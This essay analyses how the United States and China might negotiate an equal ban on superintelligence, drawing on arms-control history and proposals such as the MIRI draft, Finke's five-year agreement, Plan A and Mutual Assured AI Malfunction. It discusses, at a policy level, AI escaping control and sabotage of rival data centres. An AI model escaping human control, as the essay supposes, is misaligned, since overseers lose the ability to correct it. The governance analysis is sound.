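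In this case a leading state preferred a tiered deal but accepted an equal ban when that deal met resistance. This is evidence that leading states prefer tiers but don't always refuse equal bans, at least for a weapon they no longer need.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Members must declare their weapons and factories, and inspectors check the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed. Inspectors also visit civilian plants that make large amounts of certain chemicals. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, under rules that protect legitimate secrets. According to Meselson, inspectors made nearly 700 visits to declared sites in the first three years, and these sites included 60 former weapons plants in nine countries.

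The chemical industry helped make this possible. Meselson told Statecraft that Monsanto and DuPont each lent an employee to the negotiations, partly because chemistry had a bad name after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and companies liked to be seen opposing chemical weapons. The American pharmaceutical lobby resisted a similar inspection system for the biological convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Wampler reports that the Bush administration doubted inspectors could verify compliance and feared for its defensive research and companies' confidential information.

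Yet Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told Meselson that his industry could have welcomed inspectors into its factories because there were few secrets there. He would have kept them out of the research laboratories, where the secrets were. AI companies would find it harder to separate the two, since a training run is often both production and research, so openness would conflict more with security.

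The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in July 2023. It missed its extended deadline by more than 11 years, mostly because safe destruction was slow and people living near the sites objected to burning the weapons. Russia declared its own destruction complete in 2017, but the following year a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, and Britain blamed Russia. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. The United States stayed in the treaty and finished destroying its declared stockpile, presumably because these violations gave it no reason to want chemical weapons again.

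### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban was the same for both countries, but by the 1991 deadline the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

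When Reagan first proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, the Soviet Union already had hundreds of them and the United States had none in Europe. Moscow refused to give up existing weapons in return for the United States cancelling planned ones. NATO began to deploy American missiles in West Germany, Britain and Italy in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The bargain became possible only after the United States, which had been behind, built some of the weapons it wanted to ban. This is an awkward precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because building superintelligence to gain leverage may be fatal.

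The United States also gained more from this class of weapon, even though the Soviet Union had more of the missiles. American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes, but the Soviet ones couldn't reach the United States. Both sides could still hit most of the same targets with long-range missiles or with weapons on submarines and aircraft, which the treaty didn't restrict. Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race, accepted inspectors at Soviet missile sites and a permanent American team outside a missile factory at Votkinsk.

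The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. American officials said Russia had developed and deployed a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. They also complained that the treaty restricted the United States and Russia but not China. In 2017 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. A ban on superintelligence between the United States and China would have the same problem once a third state came close to building it, so the ban would have to cover the rest of the world fairly soon.

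### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed banning them for all countries. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and inspect all others. Any state that broke the rules would face punishment, which permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

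The final position was an equal ban, but the United States would be in an upper tier until then. That period had no set length, and its end would depend largely on the United States' own judgement of whether the controls worked. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which all states would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

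The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version. It would have had to stop its own bomb project and open its territory to foreign surveys while the Americans still had their weapons. Western countries and their allies had a reliable majority in the United Nations, so they would probably have dominated the authority. Even after the United States gave up its last bomb, American scientists would still know how to make one, while Soviet scientists would not have tested theirs. Stalin's programme was also moving fast, helped by spies inside the American one, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. He might well have rejected any plan that stopped him from building one.

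The United States also had reasons to reject Gromyko's version. It was bringing its troops home while a large Soviet army stayed in eastern Europe, and it would have given up the atomic bomb, its main counterweight to that army, before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. If nobody had yet built a bomb, they would still have had to agree on inspection, but not on who should disarm first.

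Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares America's current lead in AI to its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. He worries that China might act before the gap widens, for instance by seizing control of the Taiwan Strait and thus Taiwan's chip factories. The AI lead is much less exclusive than the monopoly was, and Anthropic itself expected others to match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. But a treaty that let American companies keep training until inspectors had reported on China would follow the same sequence as Baruch's plan, and Beijing could raise most of the objections Gromyko did.

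### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on total battleship tonnage rather than banning battleships. The United States and Britain were allowed 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure but got 60%. American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic telegrams during the conference and knew that it would accept 60%.

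Japan accepted an inferior position because it expected to do worse without a treaty. The navy took roughly a third of Japan's national budget, and the United States could easily outbuild it if Congress was willing to pay. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, argued that Japan couldn't afford a naval race with America, let alone a war. In return, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain accepted the same limit in Hong Kong, so 60% was probably enough for Japan to dominate its own waters.

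Many Japanese officers always resented the ratio, and over the next decade they gained power at the expense of Katō's supporters. The United States also built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, which made the limits look more like a restraint on Japan than on anyone else. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave. At the talks that followed, it demanded the same upper limit for all the main navies and walked out when the others refused. After Japan left, the United States eventually outbuilt it by a huge margin, much as Katō had feared.

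A follower may therefore sign an openly unequal treaty if it expects worse from a race. The treaty becomes vulnerable once the follower grows more confident or resentful. China today is stronger relative to the United States than Japan was in 1922, and it has spent years denouncing American attempts to hold it back. It would probably ask for a better ratio or larger concessions in return for signing.

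### When leaders accept an equal ban

Leading powers accepted these bans more easily when the weapon added little to their strength, when it would have helped weaker rivals more, when they kept a substitute, or when nobody had the weapon yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a clear example of the last condition. It forbids every party to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined before either had put any there.

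| Agreement | Adds little to the leader | Helps weaker rivals more | Leader's substitute | Nobody has it yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological ban, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Nuclear weapons | No |
| Chemical ban, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Nuclear and precise conventional weapons | No |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Mostly | Yes, in Moscow's case | Long-range, sea and air-launched missiles | No |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | Unclear | Missiles on land and at sea | Yes |
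| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | No | Arguably | None that could offset the Soviet army | No |

Under every successful ban in the table, the leader kept a substitute and lost little strength. Since the conditions occur together, a handful of cases can't show which matters most. In particular, there is no good example of leading powers renouncing a potentially decisive weapon only because nobody had built it.

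**Does it add little to the leader's strength?** A superintelligence that its makers could control would add enormously to a state's strength, so it fails this condition more clearly than nuclear weapons do. If nobody could control it, it would add nothing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts this lack of benefit with nuclear weapons, which do give their owner an advantage.

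Nixon had evidence of what he was giving up, because the United States had spent decades testing biological weapons. A government deciding whether to give up superintelligence would have to rely on arguments and on the behaviour of weaker systems. It would also be giving up the large benefits it hoped for. Scher contrasts the market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's share value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company, but the economic stakes in AI are plainly much higher.

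**Would it help weaker rivals more?** Anthrax was attractive to poor countries because it was cheap. Frontier AI is very expensive and needs chips that the United States has far more of than anyone else, so for now it looks more like the kind of strategic weapon that Meselson wanted America to keep. His other point, that the leader's research shows others what works, applies better to AI. Chinese laboratories already follow months behind American ones. If stolen models or better methods eventually made superintelligence cheap, the United States would have paid to develop a weapon that its weaker rivals could also afford.

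This reasoning can also lead to tiered restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Ferguson quotes, fears that someone could use AI to stumble on something ten times worse than Covid, and concludes that America has to win. A leading state will want to restrict everyone else if it thinks it can keep its discoveries to itself, and has a reason to restrict itself as well only if it expects them to leak.

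Under an equal ban, the United States would still have its nuclear weapons, conventional forces and most of today's AI. These would protect it reasonably well as long as other states complied. They might also protect it against a cheater, if Fearon is right that even human-level AI couldn't disarm a prepared nuclear power, but nobody knows whether that holds for superintelligence. The United States may lack a substitute like the one that made Soviet cheating on biological weapons tolerable, so it would have good reason to demand much better inspection than it did in 1972.

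**Does anyone have it yet?** No one has superintelligence today, so a ban would not start a Baruch-style argument over who disarms first, although the gap in models and chips could cause a milder version. Scher also points out that as long as no one has trained a dangerous model, a treaty can forbid large training runs and let people go on using the models they have. Once a dangerous model exists, the rules have to cover its use as well, and copies may be hard to find.

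States can become attached to a weapon before they finish it. Most of the tonnage that the United States scrapped under the Washington treaty was ships still under construction. Governments can therefore write off such investments, but the sums in AI are far larger. Ferguson considers a case in which four American technology companies spend $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years. Unlike a half-built battleship, a data centre would still be useful after a ban because its owner could run ordinary AI in it, though some investors are presumably paying for more than ordinary AI.

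## Negotiating paths to an equal prohibition

Leading powers gave up biological and chemical weapons partly because they could do without them. A government that expects to control superintelligence won't consider it dispensable, so negotiators would have to make a ban worth signing. The leading state signs if the ban's value to it (B) is greater than the value of its no-agreement alternative (N). Negotiators can raise B by changing the terms or adding other benefits, or lower N by making a world without a deal worse for that state.

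An agreement also has to leave the trailing state better off. Many concessions that would win Washington's support would lose Beijing's, and vice versa, because the two governments disagree about who should be ahead when development stops.

### Leaving existing AI in place

The easiest concession to a leading state is to let it keep what it has, as the MIRI draft would do with existing models. Neither government would have to move first, because neither has a superintelligence to dismantle.

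The training limit would determine how much of its commercial lead the leading state kept. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, but training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about five times that much computation, and DeepSeek's R1 took about four times. Companies in both countries would have to stop training models of this size and rely on products that gradually became outdated. An American negotiator would want a higher limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, so raising it to satisfy the leader would increase the risk to everyone.

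A treaty could instead forbid particular abilities. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the examples of an AI that can copy itself without help, do a large fraction of today's intellectual work or carry out cyberattacks of a certain severity. Washington would like this kind of ban best because companies could still improve everything else. But Finke points out that nobody has a definition of such abilities that would withstand developers' attempts to get around it. This kind of ban is also the hardest to check, since inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge what a model might do.

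China could reject this path before the United States did, because it would have to accept second place in both models and chips for as long as the ban lasted. Salib thinks China would refuse any such deal.

### Adopting the ban in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign their full draft straight away. They sketch five stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

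In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, promising among other things not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Each country would also start tracking its own chips. In stage two, senior officials would set up secure channels and give notice of large training runs. Once a year, each side would tell the other in confidence what its most consequential AI systems could do and where its data centres were, without handing over models or algorithms. In stage three, the two sides would negotiate training limits and jointly test ways to check what chips are doing. The full agreement would take effect in stage four. In stage five, the world would use the time gained to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.

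Until stage four, the leader gives up very little and learns a good deal about China's data centres. It also learns whether Beijing keeps small promises before having to rely on a large one. That evidence matters to a government that would prefer the ban only if it were at least 80% sure that China would comply.

The weakness of negotiating in stages is that the leader can benefit from the early stages and go no further. The US–China talks of 2026 have produced a dialogue and a planned incident channel, which belong to the first two stages, but both countries are still racing. Delay also weakens the ban, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. If the talks took three years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow systems as capable as those that take 2.7×10^25 FLOP today, so negotiators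 would have to lower the limit or accept a much weaker ban.

### Plan A: an enforced tie

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more detailed path in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

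In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander describes a scenario he helped write, in which several alarming advances in the late 2020s persuade an American president that the government can't control AI while the race continues. The president proposes joint regulation. Beijing agrees because it has similar worries and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes an opening step in which every country declares its computing power and the whole world stops training new models during a long negotiation.

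The two governments then take joint control of the chip supply. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them into data centres that the other government may audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of all chips. Scattered computers would be a poor substitute for data centres, since the largest successful training run on such computers has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

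In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training better models under a ceiling that rises at the same speed in both countries. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of these AIs then work under guard on making more powerful systems trustworthy. Development restarts around 2040, once everyone is very confident they know how to do this.

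For the United States and China, this is an equal ban with an end date. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a deal "between all major world powers", but Alexander describes countries other than these two as observers without much of a vote. They follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

The leader gains a great deal in absolute terms. Its companies stay in business, and Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the economy would still roughly double every year. But Washington loses its lead. Even a tie in AI models might not satisfy two governments this wary of each other. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones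 that both sides monitor.

### Whether the two governments would take it

Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists ten common criticisms of the plan. The first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, argues that China might not agree. China is about eight months behind in AI models but ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, drones and much else. A rising, confident country may not believe it is losing, so it may see no need for one of the most invasive deals in history. One of Plan A's authors replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China did catch up, the United States would want a deal more.

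The reply is reasonable, but both sides must be willing to sign the deal at the same time. They may be most likely to do so when the race is close enough for each side to fear losing. In Gan's model, however, near-equal rivals also have the least time to respond to cheating.

The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators consider it dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. Plan A's author answered that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions. A procedure may be hard to agree on, because any tie-breaking rule would favour one side, and neither the US nor China would let other countries outvote it.

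### What happens if Plan A breaks down

Alexander gives three reasons why the slowdown can't last for many decades. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. China might hide the missing 1.5% of its chips and, after somewhat more than a decade, use them to build something decisive. And better chips and methods would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too modest to track.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project wins in the scenario below 10%. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because slowing America down would itself benefit China. But China would also have to slow down nearly all of its own AI development, so it would gain less than the reader suggests.

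If a deal breaks down, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a failed deal that sets off a sudden burst of AI progress. If extinction was already 99% likely without a deal, the burst could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, the failed deal could make catastrophe much more likely.

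Plan A proposes letting each side disable the other's chips. The United States might put almost all its data centres in Mongolia and fit them with chips that stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would accept a similar arrangement. A country that broke the deal would lose the computing power it needed to race.

A switch that lets either government destroy both sides' computing power is an extraordinary thing to ask a leading state to accept. One critique points out that if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, Beijing could gain by using it. Each government would also have to trust the other's future leaders not to use the switch in an unrelated quarrel.

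In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Friedman mainly objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

Plan A also ends with superintelligence, so it postpones what an equal prohibition would forbid. The same scenario includes a longer global pause called Plan S. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

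### Payments and trades on other issues

In the earlier numerical example, a Chinese concession worth 3 was enough to make the leader rank an equal ban first. Which side should make concessions depends on the kind of ban. A low common ceiling would let China catch up, so China would owe the United States a concession, perhaps a secure supply of rare earths or better access to Chinese markets. A freeze would keep China behind, so the United States would have to offer lower tariffs or chips for ordinary AI.

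States have paid rivals to reduce a shared danger before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure Russia's nuclear material and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. China would probably demand more in return, because it is in a much stronger position than Russia was then, when it was poor and needed the help.

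Whichever side makes the first concession has to trust the other to follow. A president can quickly restore a tariff, but a company that has stopped frontier research for five years can't easily recover the lost time. Exchanging concessions in small steps tied to inspection results would reduce this problem. For example, China might receive one year's supply of chips for opening one group of data centres, then more chips for opening the next. The chips would have to go to monitored sites, because the extra computing power would otherwise leave the leader less time to respond if China cheated.

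Trades also make the ban depend on issues unrelated to AI. A dispute over steel or farm exports could stop the payments and bring down the agreement. This risk is worse with security guarantees. Beijing would value American concessions over Taiwan more than almost anything else, but Taiwan makes most of the world's best AI chips and would have strong reasons to oppose the bargain.

Smaller states may be easier to win over. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These offers would help spread a ban that the United States and China had already accepted, but would do little to persuade either country.

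### Time limits and the right to leave

A government may accept a five-year restriction even if it would refuse a permanent one. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that starts with a limit on the computation used to train AI. During that time, a new organization would propose relaxation conditions, which are tests the world must pass before the parties raise the limit. These would cover AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

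Any party could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically catch up.

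These terms make signing less frightening for a leading state because it would know it could leave. The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. It has no end date, and a departing state must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. A leading state could hardly leave and resume the race, so it would hesitate longer before signing.

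Finke admits that developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the five years preparing to speed up. The United States, with about seven times China's computing power, would be well placed to do so. Beijing might therefore think a five-year ban would only delay its loss.

The rule for deadlocks may matter more than the length of the agreement. Under Finke's proposal, a government that wants to race can reject every set of conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock keeps the ban in place because Washington and Beijing must both agree before anyone loosens the limits. A treaty could combine this rule with the review the draft already requires every three years, though a leader worried about being trapped in a ban would still prefer Finke's version.

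### The threat of sabotage

The threat of sabotage by a rival could also make the race less attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would see a competitor's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether or not the competitor kept control of it. They expect the threatened state to sabotage the project, which could mean blackmailing employees, corrupting the training process, hacking the cooling system or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

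In the earlier recalculation, a true ban was worth 0.5 to the leader, while a race was worth about 0.62 if the leader had no fear of catastrophe (C = 0). Suppose a sabotaged race is worth only 0.3, because the leader loses its data centres and risks a wider conflict. The leader then prefers the ban if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 38%. With C at 0.4, that threshold falls to 23%.

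Beijing would first make its threat of attack believable. If Washington then opened its projects to inspection, it would gain some assurance that nobody would attack the data centres behind its ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat gives states leverage over each other and that the standoff would encourage both to accept more verification over time.

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not propose a moratorium. It argues that armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger one, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would fail. A successful standoff might even remove the demand for a treaty, because if each government was sure that it could stop the other, superintelligence would stay out of reach without inspectors or concessions.

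The standoff would also be more dangerous than the nuclear standoff it is modelled on. The Plan A critique's author notes in the discussion that radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become an emergency. A government could attack too late, or attack a harmless data centre and start a war between nuclear powers.

For weaker actors, the strategy relies on nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium and keep the chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The great powers would restrain each other through threats instead. This arrangement is close to a tiered restriction, but without a treaty or any promise of later equality.

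### Pressure from states without frontier AI

Countries that can't win the race to superintelligence still supply some of the hardware used in it. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come exclusively from ASML. TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and South Korean companies make much of the memory the chips require.

A coalition of such states could ban superintelligence at home and then sell chips, memory and machines only to countries that did the same. This would apply Belfield's condition on chip buyers to the country that designs the chips. The coalition would act first and offer the leading state only continued supplies. It could tighten the restrictions as more countries joined, so that the first members didn't bear the whole cost.

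The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power, and a boycott would only slow further growth. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection. Japan and South Korea have also joined an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. A boycott would put more pressure on the United States than on China, which export controls have already cut off from the best chips. Unless China joined the ban too, the United States would see the boycott as help for its rival.

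Refusing to join a tiered treaty would be much easier than organizing a boycott. When the United States asked to keep 2% of its chemical weapons, other governments objected and it eventually dropped the demand. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the larger developing countries announced that they would sign only an equal ban on superintelligence, the leading AI states could no longer count on a tiered one. A leading state would then accept an equal ban only if it already preferred that to no agreement, and would otherwise keep racing.

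These states would also want a say in how the agreement works. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development", which could include the Netherlands or Taiwan. But the United States and China would have to approve each new member, and China would probably not approve enough American allies to put itself in a minority.

### An accident or public alarm

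MIRI thinks governments could change their minds quickly after a crisis or near miss, or if public support for regulation grew. Few payments could affect a leader's decision as much as such a change of belief. In the earlier calculations, a leader that puts the risk from racing at 5% accepts a true ban only if C is at least 3.9, but one that puts it at 15% accepts if C is at least 0.81.

But fear doesn't automatically lead to an equal ban. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Within six years, the superpowers had set up a hotline, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and completed the NPT, but neither gave up its arsenal. In 2026, Mythos prompted talks between Washington and Beijing, but they produced no limit on AI.

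The kind of accident would probably matter as much as its size. If terrorists used a freely available model to make a biological weapon, the leading states would want to keep advanced AI away from everyone else, which would favor tiered restrictions. If a system escaped from a leading American company, it would be harder to claim that the danger came only from other countries. Even then, Washington might conclude that it needed stricter rules at home, or Beijing might conclude that only Americans were careless.

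The government that had the accident would have to move first by telling its rival what had happened, even though this might reveal military or commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues recommend setting up hotlines, locating chips and developing inspection methods before a crisis, so that frightened leaders could sign an agreement that inspectors could check. Governments cannot count on a warning, because the first serious loss of control might be irreversible.

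### From tiers to a ban

A leader that insists on tiers might accept them for a limited time. In the earlier example, a leading state with a k of 1 values a tiered deal at 6 and an equal ban at 4, while the follower, also with a k of 1, values them at 6 and 22. If these are yearly values in a 20-year agreement, with tiers for the first five years and a ban after that, the leader averages 4.5 a year and the follower 18. Both do better than with no agreement, and the leader does slightly better than under an immediate ban.

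In year six, the leader would have a reason to break its promise, because it would gain 2 a year by keeping its privileges. Article VI of the NPT had neither a deadline nor a penalty for delay. A stronger promise would need a penalty of more than 2 for each year of delay.

A fixed date helps because everyone can see when a state has missed it. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about ten extra years to stop using the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and a fund supported by richer countries helped pay for the change. Both groups ended up under the same ban. But the extra time went to the weaker countries, which could hardly defy everyone else when it ran out, whereas the United States and China could defy a deadline on superintelligence.

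Automatic expiry would put the burden of negotiating on the leading states. Under the NPT, the nuclear powers keep their position if negotiations fail. An AI treaty could instead end the leading AI states' special permissions on a set date unless every party, including those in the lower tier, voted to renew them. The parties could enforce this with new chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running, an idea Scher and colleagues mention in another context. If lower-tier states controlled some of the approvals, they could stop the chips from running once the permissions expired. The system would not cover older chips, and Washington would be giving foreign governments some power over its ordinary AI.

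The non-nuclear states lost leverage when they extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995. Lower-tier states in an AI treaty could keep theirs by joining for a few years at a time and by providing chipmaking machines, market access or sites for data centres only as the leaders reduced their privileges. Threatening to withhold these is more believable than threatening to leave the treaty and build advanced AI, which most of these states couldn't do and which would endanger them too.

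A tiered transition would fail if a leading state could build superintelligence during it, because that state might then be able to ignore every penalty. The ban on superintelligence would therefore have to bind everyone from the first day, and the tiers could cover only less dangerous activities. For example, the United States and China might train models with up to 10^25 FLOP for five years while everyone else stayed below 10^24, and then come down to the same limit. Even the leaders' limit could be too high, because if training methods became three times as efficient each year, 10^25 FLOP at the end of the five years would achieve what takes about 2.4×10^27 today. To prevent this, the parties would have to restrict research as well or cut the leaders' limit by two-thirds every year.

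The more reliable the promise to move to an equal prohibition, the less leading states gain from tiers, because part of the appeal of an upper tier is the chance that it will become permanent. Lower-tier states could test leaders' intentions during the negotiations by proposing enforceable dates for the move, since a leader that rejects every such date probably hopes to stay in the upper tier.

### What each path asks of Washington and Beijing

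| Path | Washington would have to | Beijing would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Ban that leaves existing AI in place | Stop moving further ahead | Accept second place while the ban lasts |
| Staged adoption | Continue after the easy stages | Reveal its data centres before America accepts limits |
| Plan A | Accept a tie and let China disable its chips | Accept the same vulnerability |
| Payments and trades | Ease tariffs or chip controls and not reverse this later | Offer supplies or market access and not withdraw them later |
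| Five-year agreement | Trust inspections for five years | Risk an American sprint when it ends |
| Threat of sabotage | Believe that it can't protect its projects | Make the threat believable without starting a war |
| Pressure from other states | Give way to countries that it protects | Join the ban instead of profiting from America's losses |
| Accident or public alarm | Accept that its own companies are part of the danger | Stop treating American warnings as a trap |
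| Tiers, then a ban | Accept a penalty for keeping its privileges too long | Join an upper tier after denouncing American privilege |

Of the two most complete plans, the MIRI draft would leave China behind, at least at first, while Plan A would require the United States to give up its lead. A compromise would probably start with the MIRI draft, because the United States could keep its existing models and would not have to give China a switch for American data centres. The United States could then compensate China with chips for ordinary AI, delivered in instalments to monitored sites. Both countries could also agree that the ban continues unless they jointly lift it.

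Under such a deal, China would get better access to chips than it has under export controls, and the United States would get inspectors into Chinese data centres. But Washington would be giving its main rival technology it has spent years withholding, and Congress would be unlikely to approve that without a serious scare first.
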